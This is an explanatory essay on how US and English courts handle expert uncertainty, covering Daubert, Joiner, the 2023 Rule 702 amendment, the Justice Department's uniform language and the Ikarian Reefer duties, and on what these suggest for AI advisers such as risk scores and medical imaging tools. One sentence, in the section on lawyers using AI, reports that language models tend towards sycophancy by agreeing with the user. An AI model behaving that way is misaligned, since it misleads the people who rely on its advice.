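# What courts' rules on expert uncertainty suggest for AI systems that give advice

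## Experts in court and AI systems that advise

Expert evidence is opinion that a witness gives a court based on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. Courts need it when a dispute depends on a question that ordinary experience cannot answer, such as whether a chemical can cause cancer. For more than a century, judges and rule-makers, especially in the United States and England, have been working out who may give such evidence, how much certainty experts may express, and what they must disclose about the limits of their methods.

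An AI adviser is an AI system whose output a person uses to make a decision that the person remains responsible for. For example, a doctor may read a chest scan alongside a program's assessment, or a judge may set bail with a risk score in the file. Courts' experience with human experts can inform how these systems should express doubt. Much of that experience is of failure, so it is more useful as evidence about which rules work than as a model to copy.

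Whether the adviser is an expert witness or an AI system, the person who decides cannot fully check the adviser's reasoning. The essay *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* treats this as the basic paradox of expert testimony, because the people with the power to evaluate the testimony know less about the subject than the witnesses do. Learned Hand, later a celebrated American judge, asked in 1901 how jurors can choose between two statements that each rest on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Jurors need experts because they lack the knowledge themselves, but that lack also makes it hard for them to judge which expert is right. Judges have much the same problem. In 1995 a federal appeals judge described the bench as "no match for any of the witnesses whose testimony we are reviewing".

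In the philosophy thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) finds nearly the same puzzle with AI, where a layperson who gets conflicting answers from two systems has to pick one without the knowledge to judge either. But on most philosophical accounts, a speaker testifies only by intending to communicate something, and Bell presumes that present AI systems have no intentions. Bell proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human witness while keeping track of how it differs. The comparison with courts needs the same care, since some court rules work only on a witness who can take an oath or lose a professional licence.

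### Who does what in a trial

According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for American federal judges, attorneys present evidence for their clients, the judge decides whether it is admissible (whether the jury may hear it), and the jury resolves the disputed facts. If there is no jury, the judge does both jobs. The "fact finder" is whichever of them decides the facts. An ordinary witness may normally testify only to what they observed, while an expert may offer opinions. Saks (2023) notes in *Expert Evidence* that expert evidence must meet a higher standard than relevance alone.

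The parties usually choose and pay the experts. For *The State of Science in the Courtroom* (2025), Petroff interviewed seven current and retired federal judges, one of whom complained that attorneys "go out and hire the most glitzy expert" who will support their side. Courts can appoint neutral experts but do so less often. If two experts contradict each other and both use proper scientific methods, the judge may admit both and let the fact finder choose, according to the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *How Science Works* (2025).

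Four safeguards apply to an expert's opinion before the verdict. One is gatekeeping, in which the judge decides whether the opinion is reliable enough for the jury to hear. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs that decision, and the party offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. One easily missed weakness is that the judge need not make any findings unless the other side objects, as the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) notes.

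Courts also place duties on the expert, which English procedure spells out. The nearest American equivalent comes from *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), in which the Supreme Court required an expert to show in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that practitioners show in the field. The witness in that case wanted to testify that a defect had caused a tyre to fail. He had ruled out other causes with a four-factor test he had devised himself, though some of the factors pointed to improper inflation. The Court remarked that no one had argued he would have reached the same conclusion in a report to his former employer, the tyre maker Michelin.

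The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the expert before the jury, often with a rival expert's help. Cross-examination depends on the lawyer being able to find the weak point and the jurors being able to follow the exchange. The Federal Judicial Center warns that courts may not be competent to reach reasoned decisions when experts conflict on complicated and unfamiliar issues and the participants cannot fully understand the dispute.

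Finally, the judge instructs the jury on who must prove what, and may add a limiting instruction on how far jurors may rely on a particular piece of evidence. Some appeals courts caution trial judges against calling a witness an "expert" in front of jurors, because they may take the word as the court's endorsement.

### Daubert and Joiner

After *Frye v. United States* (1923), a ruling on polygraph evidence, many American judges asked only whether a method had won "general acceptance" among scientists in the field, rather than examining the science themselves. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when mothers took it during pregnancy. The trial court excluded their experts for using methods that the field did not generally accept. The U.S. Supreme Court held that general acceptance was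 no longer the sole test in federal courts and that the trial judge must decide whether scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. It listed five factors a judge may consider, none of them decisive: whether the technique can be tested or has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the ruling would turn judges into "amateur scientists". The Court also named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence", and some judges wrongly took this as permission to let juries hear shaky opinions.

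The U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) concerned experts whose conclusions went beyond their data. Robert Joiner, an electrician, had worked for years with his hands and arms in transformer fluid, some of it contaminated with industrial chemicals called PCBs. He had smoked for about eight years and developed lung cancer, which his experts argued PCBs had "promoted". They relied partly on infant mice that developed a different cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses, and partly on four studies of people. One found no grounds for linking lung cancer deaths at an Italian plant to exposure there; a second reported an increase that was not statistically significant; a third did not mention PCBs; and the people in the fourth had also swallowed toxic rice oil. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap"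 between it and the data, and need not accept a link that rests only on the expert's say-so. It also held that appeals courts must defer to the trial judge on such rulings unless the judge abused his or her discretion, which leaves room for two judges to treat similar testimony differently. Justice Stevens dissented in part. He thought the majority had rejected the studies one at a time, when the experts had relied on all of them together along with Joiner's medical records. This is a fair worry, because several weak studies can add up to a decent case. The majority replied only that the trial judge could find the studies insufficient "whether individually or in combination".

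### Group data and single cases

Even with four good studies of PCB workers, Joiner's experts would have had a problem, because the studies would have been about other people. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) write in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* that "scientists generalize while courts particularize". Researchers compare groups because chance and many other causes affect any one person, and the effect of a single cause stands out only across many people. Courts "individualize", as one of Petroff's judges put it, because they have to decide about the person in front of them.

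In toxic exposure cases, the law distinguishes *general causation*, whether the exposure can cause the injury in anyone, from *specific causation*, whether it caused this plaintiff's injury. Group studies address general causation, but *Differential Etiology*, an article on proof in such cases, stresses that a plaintiff must also prove specific causation.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that leukaemia strikes 10 in every 100,000 workers who never handle a certain solvent and 15 in every 100,000 who do, and that the solvent accounts for the whole difference. General causation is then settled. But of the 15 exposed workers who fall ill, about 10 would have fallen ill anyway, and nothing in the figures identifies the other five. For any one of the 15, the chance that the solvent was responsible is about one in three, which falls short of the "more likely than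 not" standard of a civil trial. The group figures alone would meet that standard only if the rate among exposed workers passed 20 in 100,000, double the background rate. (Even this assumes that the solvent adds cases and never brings forward a cancer that would have come later, which is part of what Joiner alleged.)

Faigman and colleagues propose that courts apply different admissibility standards to the two kinds of claim. *Framework* evidence describes the general finding, and *diagnostic* evidence applies it to the case at hand. In their example, a 38-year-old woman with breast cancer sues a doctor who never recommended a mammogram. One expert gives framework evidence, reporting research that the best age for the test is between 40 and 50. Another knows the research but would give diagnostic evidence, testifying from experience with hundreds of patients that this woman should have had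 the test at 35. At present, they say, courts sometimes limit experts to the general finding and sometimes let them testify about the individual, and rarely explain why.

The second expert's clinical experience has the same problem, because it is also knowledge of other patients, just not written down. Doctors face this problem daily, since screening research can inform a decision about one patient but cannot determine it. Similarly, a caseworker who learns that three in ten families with a certain history later came to harm still has to decide about one family without knowing whether it is among the three.

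### Calibration, discrimination and overstatement

Group figures can still support a useful statement about one person if the adviser states it with the right amount of confidence. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If an adviser is well calibrated, statements made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well stated confidence separates an adviser's right answers from the wrong ones.

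Suppose two advisers answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 80 right. Both are more accurate on the same 50 questions than on the other 50, and they differ only in the confidence they state.

| Questions | Right answers, each adviser | Confidence stated by A | Confidence stated by B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 easier ones | 45 (90%) | 90% | 99% |
| 50 harder ones | 35 (70%) | 70% | 95% |

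Only A is calibrated. Someone who believes B's figures expects about 3 errors in 100 answers and gets 20. If this person acts only on advice given with at least 90% confidence, they act on 50 of A's answers and are wrong 5 times. With B, they act on all 100 answers and are wrong 20 times, although A and B are equally accurate.

Their discrimination is identical, because both give the higher figure to the same 50 questions. A listener who had B's track record could read "99%" as 90% and "95%" as 70% and lose no information. An adviser who said "80%" every time and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, so the figures wouldn't help a listener decide which answers to double-check.

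*Overstatement* means stating a conclusion with more certainty than the method behind it supports. B overstates all 100 answers, including the 80 that are right. An expert can also overstate without using numbers. The National Academies and Federal Judicial Center cite a 2018 appeal, *United States v. Machado-Erazo*, in which a witness had testified to the precise location of a defendant's phone when the technology could place it only within a general area.

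Checking an adviser's error rate or calibration requires cases with independently known answers. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) opens with a judge's story of asking an expert witness for his method's error rate, the share of test cases with known answers that it gets wrong. The witness said it was zero, because every case in which he had testified had ended in a conviction. Those convictions can't show that his method was right if the judge or jury relied partly on his testimony to reach them. A single outcome isn't enough to judge calibration either, since an adviser who says "70%" and turns out wrong once may be perfectly calibrated. Calibration is measured over a group of answers, and an adviser who is calibrated over all patients may still be overconfident about the younger ones.

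### AI advisers in use

Baker and Hobart (2025) report in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* that some American state courts already use algorithmic risk assessments in bail, parole and even sentencing decisions, though not all of these tools rely on machine learning. Many courtroom safeguards still apply. A judge takes responsibility for a bail or sentencing decision, and the defendant usually has a lawyer and some route of appeal. But the rules of evidence, including those on gatekeeping, generally do not govern bail and sentencing hearings, and the lawyer cannot cross-examine a score. The score also blurs the line between framework and diagnostic evidence, since it describes one defendant but is based on data about other people.

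Bell mentions a medical system from Qure.AI, trained on chest radiographs, that helps physicians manage lung nodules. The physician remains responsible, as a judge does, but no opposing party has a reason to challenge the system's reading. Any gatekeeping happens when a regulator or hospital approves the product, long before a given patient arrives. Medicine has an advantage over most trials because a biopsy or later scan often shows whether a nodule was cancerous. A hospital can therefore collect the known answers that the witness in Skene's story lacked.

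Lawyers also now use AI platforms for legal research and drafting, according to Baker and Hobart. An opponent and a judge will read whatever a lawyer files, which gives some protection against a bad answer, but they don't check advice that never leaves the office. The lawyer can question a language model at length, somewhat like cross-examining a witness, but its answers are hard to test this way because, as Bell notes, such models tend towards sycophancy, or agreeing with the user.

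These settings most often lack an opponent. In a trial, the other side has a motive to object, hire a rival expert and look for gaps between the data and the conclusion, and the judge's gatekeeping usually starts with that side's objection. A physician working alone with a scan and a program's reading of it has to think of any objections without that prompting.

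## The American rule against overstated expert opinion

American experts have often overstated their conclusions, even with an opposing lawyer and a judge in the room. In *United States v. Mahone* (2006), a federal appeals court found nothing wrong with testimony that the method for matching shoeprints had a zero error rate. In *United States v. Casey* (2013), a trial judge declined to limit the testimony of a ballistics expert who was 100 percent certain of a match, following what the judge called a "long-standing tradition" of letting such experts testify unfettered. Both examples come from *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) by Daniel Capra, a Fordham University law professor who has been the reporter, in effect the chief drafter, for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules since 1996. The committee, which proposes changes to the federal rules, spent six years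 on the problem and ended with a small change to Rule 702, which took effect on 1 December 2023.

### The scientists' report and the first draft

The work began in 2016, when Eric Lander phoned Capra. Lander co-chaired a project for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) that was reviewing forensic testimony in federal and state courts. The project's report dealt with *feature comparison*, in which an examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or shoeprint, with a sample from a known source. Lander wanted the committee to write a note setting standards for such testimony. Capra replied that by law a committee note can only accompany a change to a rule. Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 and attach a long note to that. Capra again said no, because committee policy limits a note to explaining the change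 in the text.

The PCAST report still convinced Capra that forensic testimony needed new safeguards, and in October 2017 the committee held a symposium with statisticians, judges, legal scholars and Justice Department lawyers. Capra concluded from the report and the symposium that virtually all forensic disciplines relied on the examiner's subjective judgement and on premises that nobody had established empirically, with no indication of how often examiners were wrong. He also concluded that forensic experts routinely testified with more certainty than their methods supported, and that courts allowed them to do so.

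Some of this testimony had helped to convict innocent people. *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review of 137 trial transcripts from wrongful convictions. Of these, 60 percent contained invalid forensic testimony, including statistics with no empirical support and testimony that played down evidence in the defendant's favour. The review covered only wrongful convictions, so the figure doesn't show how common such testimony is in general.

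Capra, with Lander's help, first drafted a separate rule for forensic witnesses, numbered 707. It would have required the party calling the witness to produce studies showing that the method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and evidence that the examiner was proficient at it. The witness would also have had to state accurately, based on adequate empirical evidence, what a match meant. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules later reused the number for an unrelated draft on AI output, which it revised and kept for further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

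The committee rejected this draft rule on forensic evidence. It overlapped with Rule 702, and judges who couldn't tell the two apart would probably have kept using the rule they knew. It also left "forensic" undefined, so it was unclear whether the rule covered arson investigators as well as fingerprint examiners. Some members asked why forensic science should have its own rule when courts also admitted doubtful expert testimony on human factors and linguistic patterns. The committee also rejected a best-practices manual, partly because most courts had stuck to their precedents after earlier critical reports from scientists, and a manual seemed unlikely to have more effect.

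### The rejected overstatement clause

Capra then tried a shorter provision that would apply to every expert. Rule 702 already had four lettered requirements: the expert's knowledge must help the fact finder, the testimony must have a sufficient factual basis, the methods must be reliable, and the expert must have applied them reliably. Clause (e) would have added a fifth, forbidding experts to go beyond "the conclusions that reasonably may be drawn" from reliably applying their methods. Capra reasoned that the committee could not analyse data as PCAST had, but could regulate experts who claimed too much. No scientific testing is needed to see that a method with no known error rate cannot support a claim of zero error.

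To show the need for the rule, Capra gave the committee a digest of case law. According to the digest, forensic experts had overstated their opinions in about 25 percent of reported federal criminal cases, presumably counting only cases with forensic testimony, since many prosecutions involve none. Reported cases are a skewed sample because judges tend to write opinions when someone has objected. The digest is good evidence that courts often allowed overstatement when they could have stopped it, but weaker evidence of how often experts overstate in ordinary trials.

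Experts outside forensic science also have an incentive to overstate their opinions. Capra quotes Judge Lewis Kaplan on a survey in which 84 percent of lawyers said that when they chose an expert, it mattered how adamantly the expert supported their position, and 64 percent of experts thought that being willing to draw firm conclusions helped them get hired.

The clause was disputed mainly because it applied to all experts. The committee's chair at the time, Judge Debra Livingston, told a panel of judges in 2019 that the "principal motivating factor" had been concern about feature comparison, according to Friday, Eldredge & Clark's *Wrestling with Expert Opinions* (2020). But the clause would also have covered an accident investigator who testifies that the defendant "definitely" caused a crash by leaving his lane. Members worried that lawyers would fight over the wording of virtually every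 opinion, including whether a word like "definitely" is an overstatement, and groups representing plaintiffs and defendants both wrote to object. The worry seems reasonable for one-off judgements like the investigator's, which may have no measured error rate to compare the word with, but it is much weaker for a claim of zero error.

Some members also thought the clause unnecessary, because an expert who claims more than a method can support has not applied it reliably and already fails clause (d). Capra accepted the logic but pointed out that experts were overstating their conclusions under that very rule. The committee debated this in November 2020, and the minutes appear in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Agenda for Committee Meeting* (2021). Judge Patrick Schiltz, who had taken over as chair, doubted that trial judges were unaware they could limit an expert's conclusions, and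 asked whether the real problem was defence lawyers who failed to object. Capra answered that federal courts overwhelmingly admitted forensic testimony because earlier courts had, and that the power to limit conclusions was easy to overlook in the rule. The committee's federal public defender, whose office represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, argued that an explicit clause would put judges and defence lawyers on notice. The only drawback she saw was that prosecutors might have to do more work to defend their experts.

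The main opponent was the Justice Department, which employs many forensic examiners and has a seat on the committee. It asked for a delay while it wrote guidelines on what its examiners could say, and suggested that the committee monitor the issue and return to it if necessary. Capra writes that "monitoring and studies are where rule amendments go to die," and that since 1996 only one amendment to the evidence rules had passed over the Department's objection.

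The committee said in its official report, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), that it rejected the clause because clause (d) already covered the problem and because a rule for all experts might have unintended consequences. It mentioned hearing "extensively" from the Department but did not list the Department's opposition as a reason. Capra, who was present, is sure that the Department's arguments persuaded some members.

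### What the amended rule requires

The committee settled on a compromise that Judges Caroline Kuhl and Thomas Schroeder had suggested, a change of a few words in clause (d).

| Version | What the party calling the expert must show |
| --- | --- |
| Clause (d) before the amendment | "the expert has reliably applied" the methods to the facts |
| Clause (e), rejected | the witness "does not overstate the conclusions" that the methods, reliably applied, can support |
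| Clause (d) since December 2023 | "the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application" of the methods to the facts |

The new wording shifted the judge's attention from what the expert had done to what the expert concluded. If a fingerprint examiner followed every step of the laboratory's procedure and then testified that an error was impossible, a prosecutor could argue under the old clause that the examiner had applied the method properly and that the defence could challenge anything else in cross-examination. Under the new clause, the judge has to ask whether the method, properly applied, can support that opinion, which it can't. The Supreme Court had already told judges in *Joiner* to look for a gap between data and conclusion, and the committee presented the change as consistent with that case.

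The new text also let the committee write the kind of note Lander had wanted, though much shorter. A Justice Department lawyer had warned that the rewording was a "Trojan horse" for a long note on forensic evidence. Capra, Schiltz and the Department negotiated the forensic passage word for word.

In that passage, the committee wrote that each opinion "must stay within the bounds" of what the expert's basis and method can support. It said the judge has a role because jurors may lack the knowledge to see when a conclusion goes too far. Forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty or a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" if their method is subjective and therefore open to error. Before admitting forensic testimony, the judge should, where possible, get an estimate of the method's error rate, based where appropriate on studies of how often it gives accurate results. An examiner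 who testifies that two items share features may draw only the inferences that the method reasonably allows.

The committee added that judges need not "nitpick" an opinion to get a perfect statement of what the method can support. This addresses the fear of endless disputes over wording, but each judge must still decide what counts as nitpicking. The advice on certainty also appears in the note, not in the rule, and even there it is worded as "should" rather than "must".

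The amendment also clarifies the standard of proof and who applies it. Since 2000, Rule 702 had required a sufficient factual basis and a reliable application of the method, but many courts left weaknesses in either for the jury to weigh. To find the proper standard, judges had to follow a footnote in *Daubert* to Rule 104(a), which doesn't mention a standard of proof, and then to a 1987 Supreme Court case that supplies one. The rule now states the standard, "more likely than not", and makes clear that the court applies it. The party calling the expert still has to show only that the opinion is reliable, not that it is correct.

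This half drew most of the public's attention. The committee received more than 500 comments on Rule 702, many of them hostile, especially those from plaintiffs' lawyers. Many objected that existing law presumed expert testimony to be reliable and that the amendment would change this. Capra took these comments as support for the amendment, since the law had never contained that presumption.

### "Reasonable degree of scientific certainty"

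For decades American lawyers have asked experts whether they hold an opinion to a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", or medical certainty, or some other kind. In *United States v. Taylor* (2009), for instance, a judge let an expert testify to within a "reasonable degree of certainty in the firearms examination field" that a bullet came from the suspect's rifle.

Scientists don't use the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty," though it sounds like a scientific standard. The National Institute of Justice's *Uncertainty Ahead* (2018) explains that the phrase has no scientific definition outside the courtroom, that scientists don't learn it in training or use it in peer review, and that the federal rules on experts don't require it. Very few states require it, but many still ask for it. Lawyers use it to signal that an opinion is more than speculation.

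Lawyers do not agree on how much more. *Black's Law Dictionary* defines the medical version as a showing that a particular stimulus more likely than not caused the injury, meaning a probability above 50 percent. Others have argued that jurors in a criminal trial may hear it as "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard the prosecution must meet to convict. Suppose an examiner uses the phrase in 100 cases and is right in 70. The examiner has, if anything, claimed too little if the phrase means "more likely than not", but has badly overstated all 100 conclusions if it means "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody can check the examiner's calibration without first deciding what the phrase means. And if the examiner attaches it to every opinion, jurors cannot use it to tell the stronger opinions from the weaker ones.

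In September 2016 the Attorney General directed federal forensic laboratories to ensure that their examiners stopped using the phrase, and asked federal prosecutors to avoid it unless a judge or the law required it. The National Institute of Justice wrote in 2018 that no study had determined whether the phrase misleads jurors or whether dropping it would affect verdicts. The case against the phrase therefore rests on its lack of a settled meaning rather than on evidence of harm. The committee's note does not bar such testimony where the law governing a claim requires an opinion to a particular degree of certainty.

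### The Justice Department's uniform language

The Department's alternative to clause (e) was a set of guidelines called the Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports. They are a form of limiting language, which is wording an expert must use to avoid overstating a conclusion. By November 2020 the Department had published versions for 16 forensic disciplines. An examiner bound by the guidelines may not claim a zero error rate, call the method infallible or testify to a "reasonable degree of certainty".

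The examiner may still announce a "source identification". For marks left by tools, this means the examiner has seen enough agreement to provide "extremely strong support" for the proposition that both marks came from the same source and "extremely weak support" for the proposition that they came from different ones. These phrases resemble a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is, but they are not based on one. According to Capra, the Department's own language makes clear that the strength of support is the examiner's opinion and has no statistical foundation.

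This is the most serious of Capra's four criticisms. Department lawyers explained the difference between a "source identification" and a "match" to him at four meetings, but he never understood it. He asks how a juror could follow the distinction if someone with 40 years' experience of evidence law can't. He also wonders what a juror would make of an examiner who identifies the source "but not to the exclusion of all other sources". He thinks naming the source is an overstatement when the method is subjective and prone to error, even with a disclaimer.

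His other criticisms concern enforcement. A defendant has no remedy if a federal examiner breaks the guidelines, even if the breach leads to an unjust conviction or guilty plea. The guidelines don't bind experts from outside the Department, although state examiners often give the ballistics testimony in federal cases. A later administration could also drop the guidelines much more easily than it could undo a rule of evidence.

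At the November 2020 meeting, the Department's lawyers argued that forensic science was changing too fast for a rule. Elizabeth Shapiro called the PCAST report obsolete and the uniform language "more nimble". National forensic organisations were adopting that language, and two federal trial courts had referred to it in rulings on expert testimony. Ted Hunt, the Department's forensic specialist, said that examiners now routinely conceded they could be wrong. He cited studies since 2016 with false positive rates below 1 percent for fingerprints and firearms, and said that a second examiner would catch even those errors. The minute-taker noted that Hunt did not mention whether the second examiner would know the first one's result. Hunt also argued that jurors tend to undervalue forensic evidence because they have heard about famous exonerations.

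The Department was right that it could revise a guideline faster than the committee could amend a rule. But it conceded that the guideline's language did not bind state examiners, and could say only that it hoped they would follow it. Judge Schroeder thought federal prosecutors should have to hold any state examiner they called as a witness to the same wording. Hunt's error rates also do little to support the term "source identification". An examiner with a measured false positive rate below 1 percent can give the jury that figure, along with the studies' limits, and has less need for a phrase like "extremely strong support". Hunt acknowledged that such rates are hard to extend to all examiners in all disciplines.

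### Whether jurors notice a breach

Weak enforcement might matter less if jurors could tell when an expert went beyond the guidelines. Cassidy Koolmees, a graduate student in legal psychology at Florida International University, worked with colleagues to test whether jurors could, and presented the results at a forensic science conference. Samantha Springer, a research assistant at a forensic statistics centre, wrote an account of the study.

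The researchers assigned each participant to listen to one of six versions of a full mock trial that included forensic evidence. The expert broke the Department's guidelines between zero and five times, depending on the version. Afterwards the participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were in it. They also rated the expert's credibility, the clarity of the testimony, and the strength, quality and usefulness of the evidence.

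Jurors who heard five breaches found the expert as credible, and the evidence as strong and useful, as jurors who heard none. Only the quality ratings showed a statistically significant difference, and jurors seemed to notice a drop only with four or five breaches. Springer's account of the verdicts is unclear. She writes that quality was the only measure that differed, but then refers to a change in guilty verdicts between the version with no breaches and those with four or five. She gives no sample size or percentages, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study could have missed.

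In a follow-up experiment with firmer numbers, the same group tested whether a short training video or special jury instructions would help mock jurors recognise poor testimony about a latent print (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making*). *Improving Juror Comprehension of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making* (Goldfarb, Lothridge and colleagues, 2025) reports that 509 of the 641 American adults recruited completed the study and passed the attention checks. Participants watched a 45-minute mock trial. The expert kept to the Department's guidelines in one version and broke three of them in another, according to an article LaBat and co-authors wrote for general readers.

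LaBat and colleagues found that jurors who had not seen the video rated good and bad testimony almost the same. The differences were between −0.07 and 0.11 standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small. Jurors who had seen the video rated the rule-breaking expert lower, by 0.52 standard deviations for credibility and 0.67 for trustworthiness. But their ratings of the print evidence and their verdicts did not change, and the special instructions had no effect.

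One explanation is that jurors don't know the guidelines, so a breach sounds to them like ordinary expert testimony. The video's effect on ratings of the expert supports this, but the explanation doesn't account for why the video didn't change verdicts. Another possibility is that testimony that follows the guidelines already persuades jurors that the print is the defendant's, so "zero error rate" adds little. Springer mentions earlier experiments that fit this idea, in which guilty verdicts stayed about the same however strongly the expert worded a match and fell slightly only when the result was inconclusive. One of these experiments used firearms testimony, and CSAFE, the centre where Springer works, says the result shows that many limits on how experts word their conclusions probably won't have the intended effect.

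Both explanations are reasons not to rely on jurors to enforce limiting language, since jurors either miss the breach or vote the same way regardless. The second would also limit what the guidelines can achieve. If a "source identification" convinces jurors as thoroughly as a claim of certainty, forbidding the claim would make testimony more accurate without making jurors more cautious.

### Rulings since the amendment

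The amended rule relies on judges, and its drafters weren't sure judges would follow it. At the 2020 meeting, a committee member asked whether modest clarifying amendments had worked before. Capra said they usually had, but agreed with another member that clause (e) would have been more effective. *Proposed Changes to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2022), first published in a forensic standards newsletter, described the changes as a "course-correction signal" for courts to be more vigorous, without altering the rule's meaning.

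Appeals courts have responded to the part about the burden of proof. Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a business-side legal group, describes how judges used to leave doubts about an expert's factual basis to the jury as questions of credibility. By early 2026, "arguably" ten of the 13 federal appeals courts were applying the amended standard as the committee had intended, according to *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26* (Mickus, Gray and colleagues, 2026). That paper was written for a meeting of defence lawyers, who benefit if judges believe there is a consensus, so the count warrants some caution.

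In *Sprafka v. Medical Device Business Services* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a ruling that excluded a plaintiff's expert and ended the case without a trial. The judges cited the committee's note, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *New Rule 702 decisions, legislation improve expert evidence standards*. In a 2025 case about a pharmaceutical product, Delaware's Supreme Court held that the state's own Rule 702 follows the federal rule, including the recent amendment, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. This is encouraging because members of the committee thought that the problems with forensic testimony were worst in state courts.

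Opponents of the amendment had warned that it would allow judges to take over the jury's job of finding facts (Debrosse and Patterson, 2025, *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony*). They could point to *Sprafka*, since no jury heard the case. Supporters would answer that the plaintiff's expert failed a test that had been in the rule since 2000.

Neither *Sprafka* nor the Delaware case shows that the amendment has changed what an expert may say on the stand. Both were product suits about whether to admit an expert's opinion at all, and a judge who excludes an expert doesn't have to decide how strongly that expert may speak. The note's passage on forensic certainty matters most in criminal trials, where the overstating expert usually testifies for the prosecution. A company facing a large product claim has good reason to pay lawyers to challenge the other side's experts, but someone accused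 of a crime may have a public defender with many other clients and little time to object, and gatekeeping usually depends on an objection.

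## The English expert's duty to disclose limits

English courts rely less on an opponent's objection than on a duty that experts owe the court, whichever side is paying them. The classic statement of that duty comes from a dispute over the *Ikarian Reefer*, a ship that ran aground on 12 April 1985 and was then abandoned by her crew because of a fire. Estates Gazette reports that the insurer refused to pay because it believed the owners were behind both the grounding and the fire. Mr Justice Cresswell found for the owners in 1993 and set out experts' duties to the court in his judgment. The Court of Appeal later reversed his finding about the ship but endorsed his account of the duties, which the UK Register of Expert Witnesses' *The 'Cresswell' Principles of Expert Evidence* (2000) describes as widely accepted.

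### The duties in 1993 and now

Cresswell took most of his seven duties from earlier cases. The Expert Witness Institute's *Ikarian Reefer* reprints them, and in substance they require an expert to:

1. produce independent work that the needs of the lawsuit have not shaped;
2. give the court unbiased help within his or her expertise, and never act as an advocate;
3. state the facts and assumptions behind the opinion, including facts that count against it;
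4. say when a question falls outside his or her expertise;
5. call an opinion provisional if there is too little data, and state any qualification it needs;
6. tell the other side, and the court where appropriate, about any change of mind on an important point;
7. give the other side the photographs, calculations and similar documents that the report refers to.

*Part 35* of the Ministry of Justice's Civil Procedure Rules now governs experts in civil cases. Under it, an expert's duty to help the court "overrides any obligation" to whoever instructs or pays them. The Ministry's *Practice Direction 35* gives the details, repeating most of Cresswell's list and adding to it.

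Where opinions within a field differ, the expert must also summarise the range and give reasons for his or her own view. Suppose a patient loses a leg and sues the hospital for operating too late. Her expert, a surgeon, puts the chance that prompt surgery would have saved the leg at 60 percent, while most surgeons would put it between 30 and 60. A judge who hears only "60 percent" will probably find for the patient on this point, since the figure meets the "more likely than not" standard. If the surgeon follows the rule, the judge also learns that 60 percent is the top of the range and can ask whether the surgeon has good reasons for choosing it.

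An expert who cannot reach a definite opinion, for example because they have too little information, must say so. Experts may therefore decline to give a conclusion (*abstention*), even though a paying client may not welcome it.

The report must also give the substance of all material instructions, written or spoken. If a solicitor told an accountant to assume that a business would have kept growing by 10 percent a year, the judge should be able to see that the assumption came from the solicitor. But the expert writes the summary, and the other side normally can't question the expert about the instructions or demand the documents behind them unless it first gives the court reasonable grounds to think the summary is inaccurate or incomplete. That is difficult without seeing those documents.

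Finally, the expert signs a statement of truth confirming that the report separates facts within the expert's own knowledge from other facts, and that the opinions are the expert's "true and complete professional opinions". An expert who signs without an honest belief in the contents risks proceedings for contempt of court. This sanction applies to dishonesty, not to an expert who sincerely claims 99 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time.

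The criminal rules contain most of the same duties. *Part 19 Expert Evidence*, from the 2020 rules, also requires experts to define their area of expertise in the report. The party calling an expert must tell the other side anything it knows that might reasonably undermine the opinion's reliability or the expert's credibility or impartiality, and the expert must give that party any such information. New rules replaced the 2020 ones on 6 October 2025, according to The Academy of Experts' *Criminal Procedure Rules changes for experts* (2025). *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2025* (2025) kept the same headings for Part 19.

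Since 18 November 2025, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) has also required experts in criminal cases to disclose past adverse findings by a professional body or regulator, even if they have since resolved the problem. They must disclose any relevant official warning about a method too. A juror who can't follow the science can still understand that a regulator has warned against the method. Part 35 and its practice direction have no equivalent requirement about an expert's own record.

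### Joint statements and concurrent evidence

A civil court can order the opposing experts to meet before trial, usually without the lawyers. The experts try to agree, then sign a statement of what they agree and disagree on, with short reasons for each disagreement. They don't need their clients' permission to sign, and an expert who has significantly changed an opinion must add a note explaining why. Lawyers can't refer to the discussion at trial unless the parties agree otherwise, so an expert can concede a point in the meeting without being quoted later.

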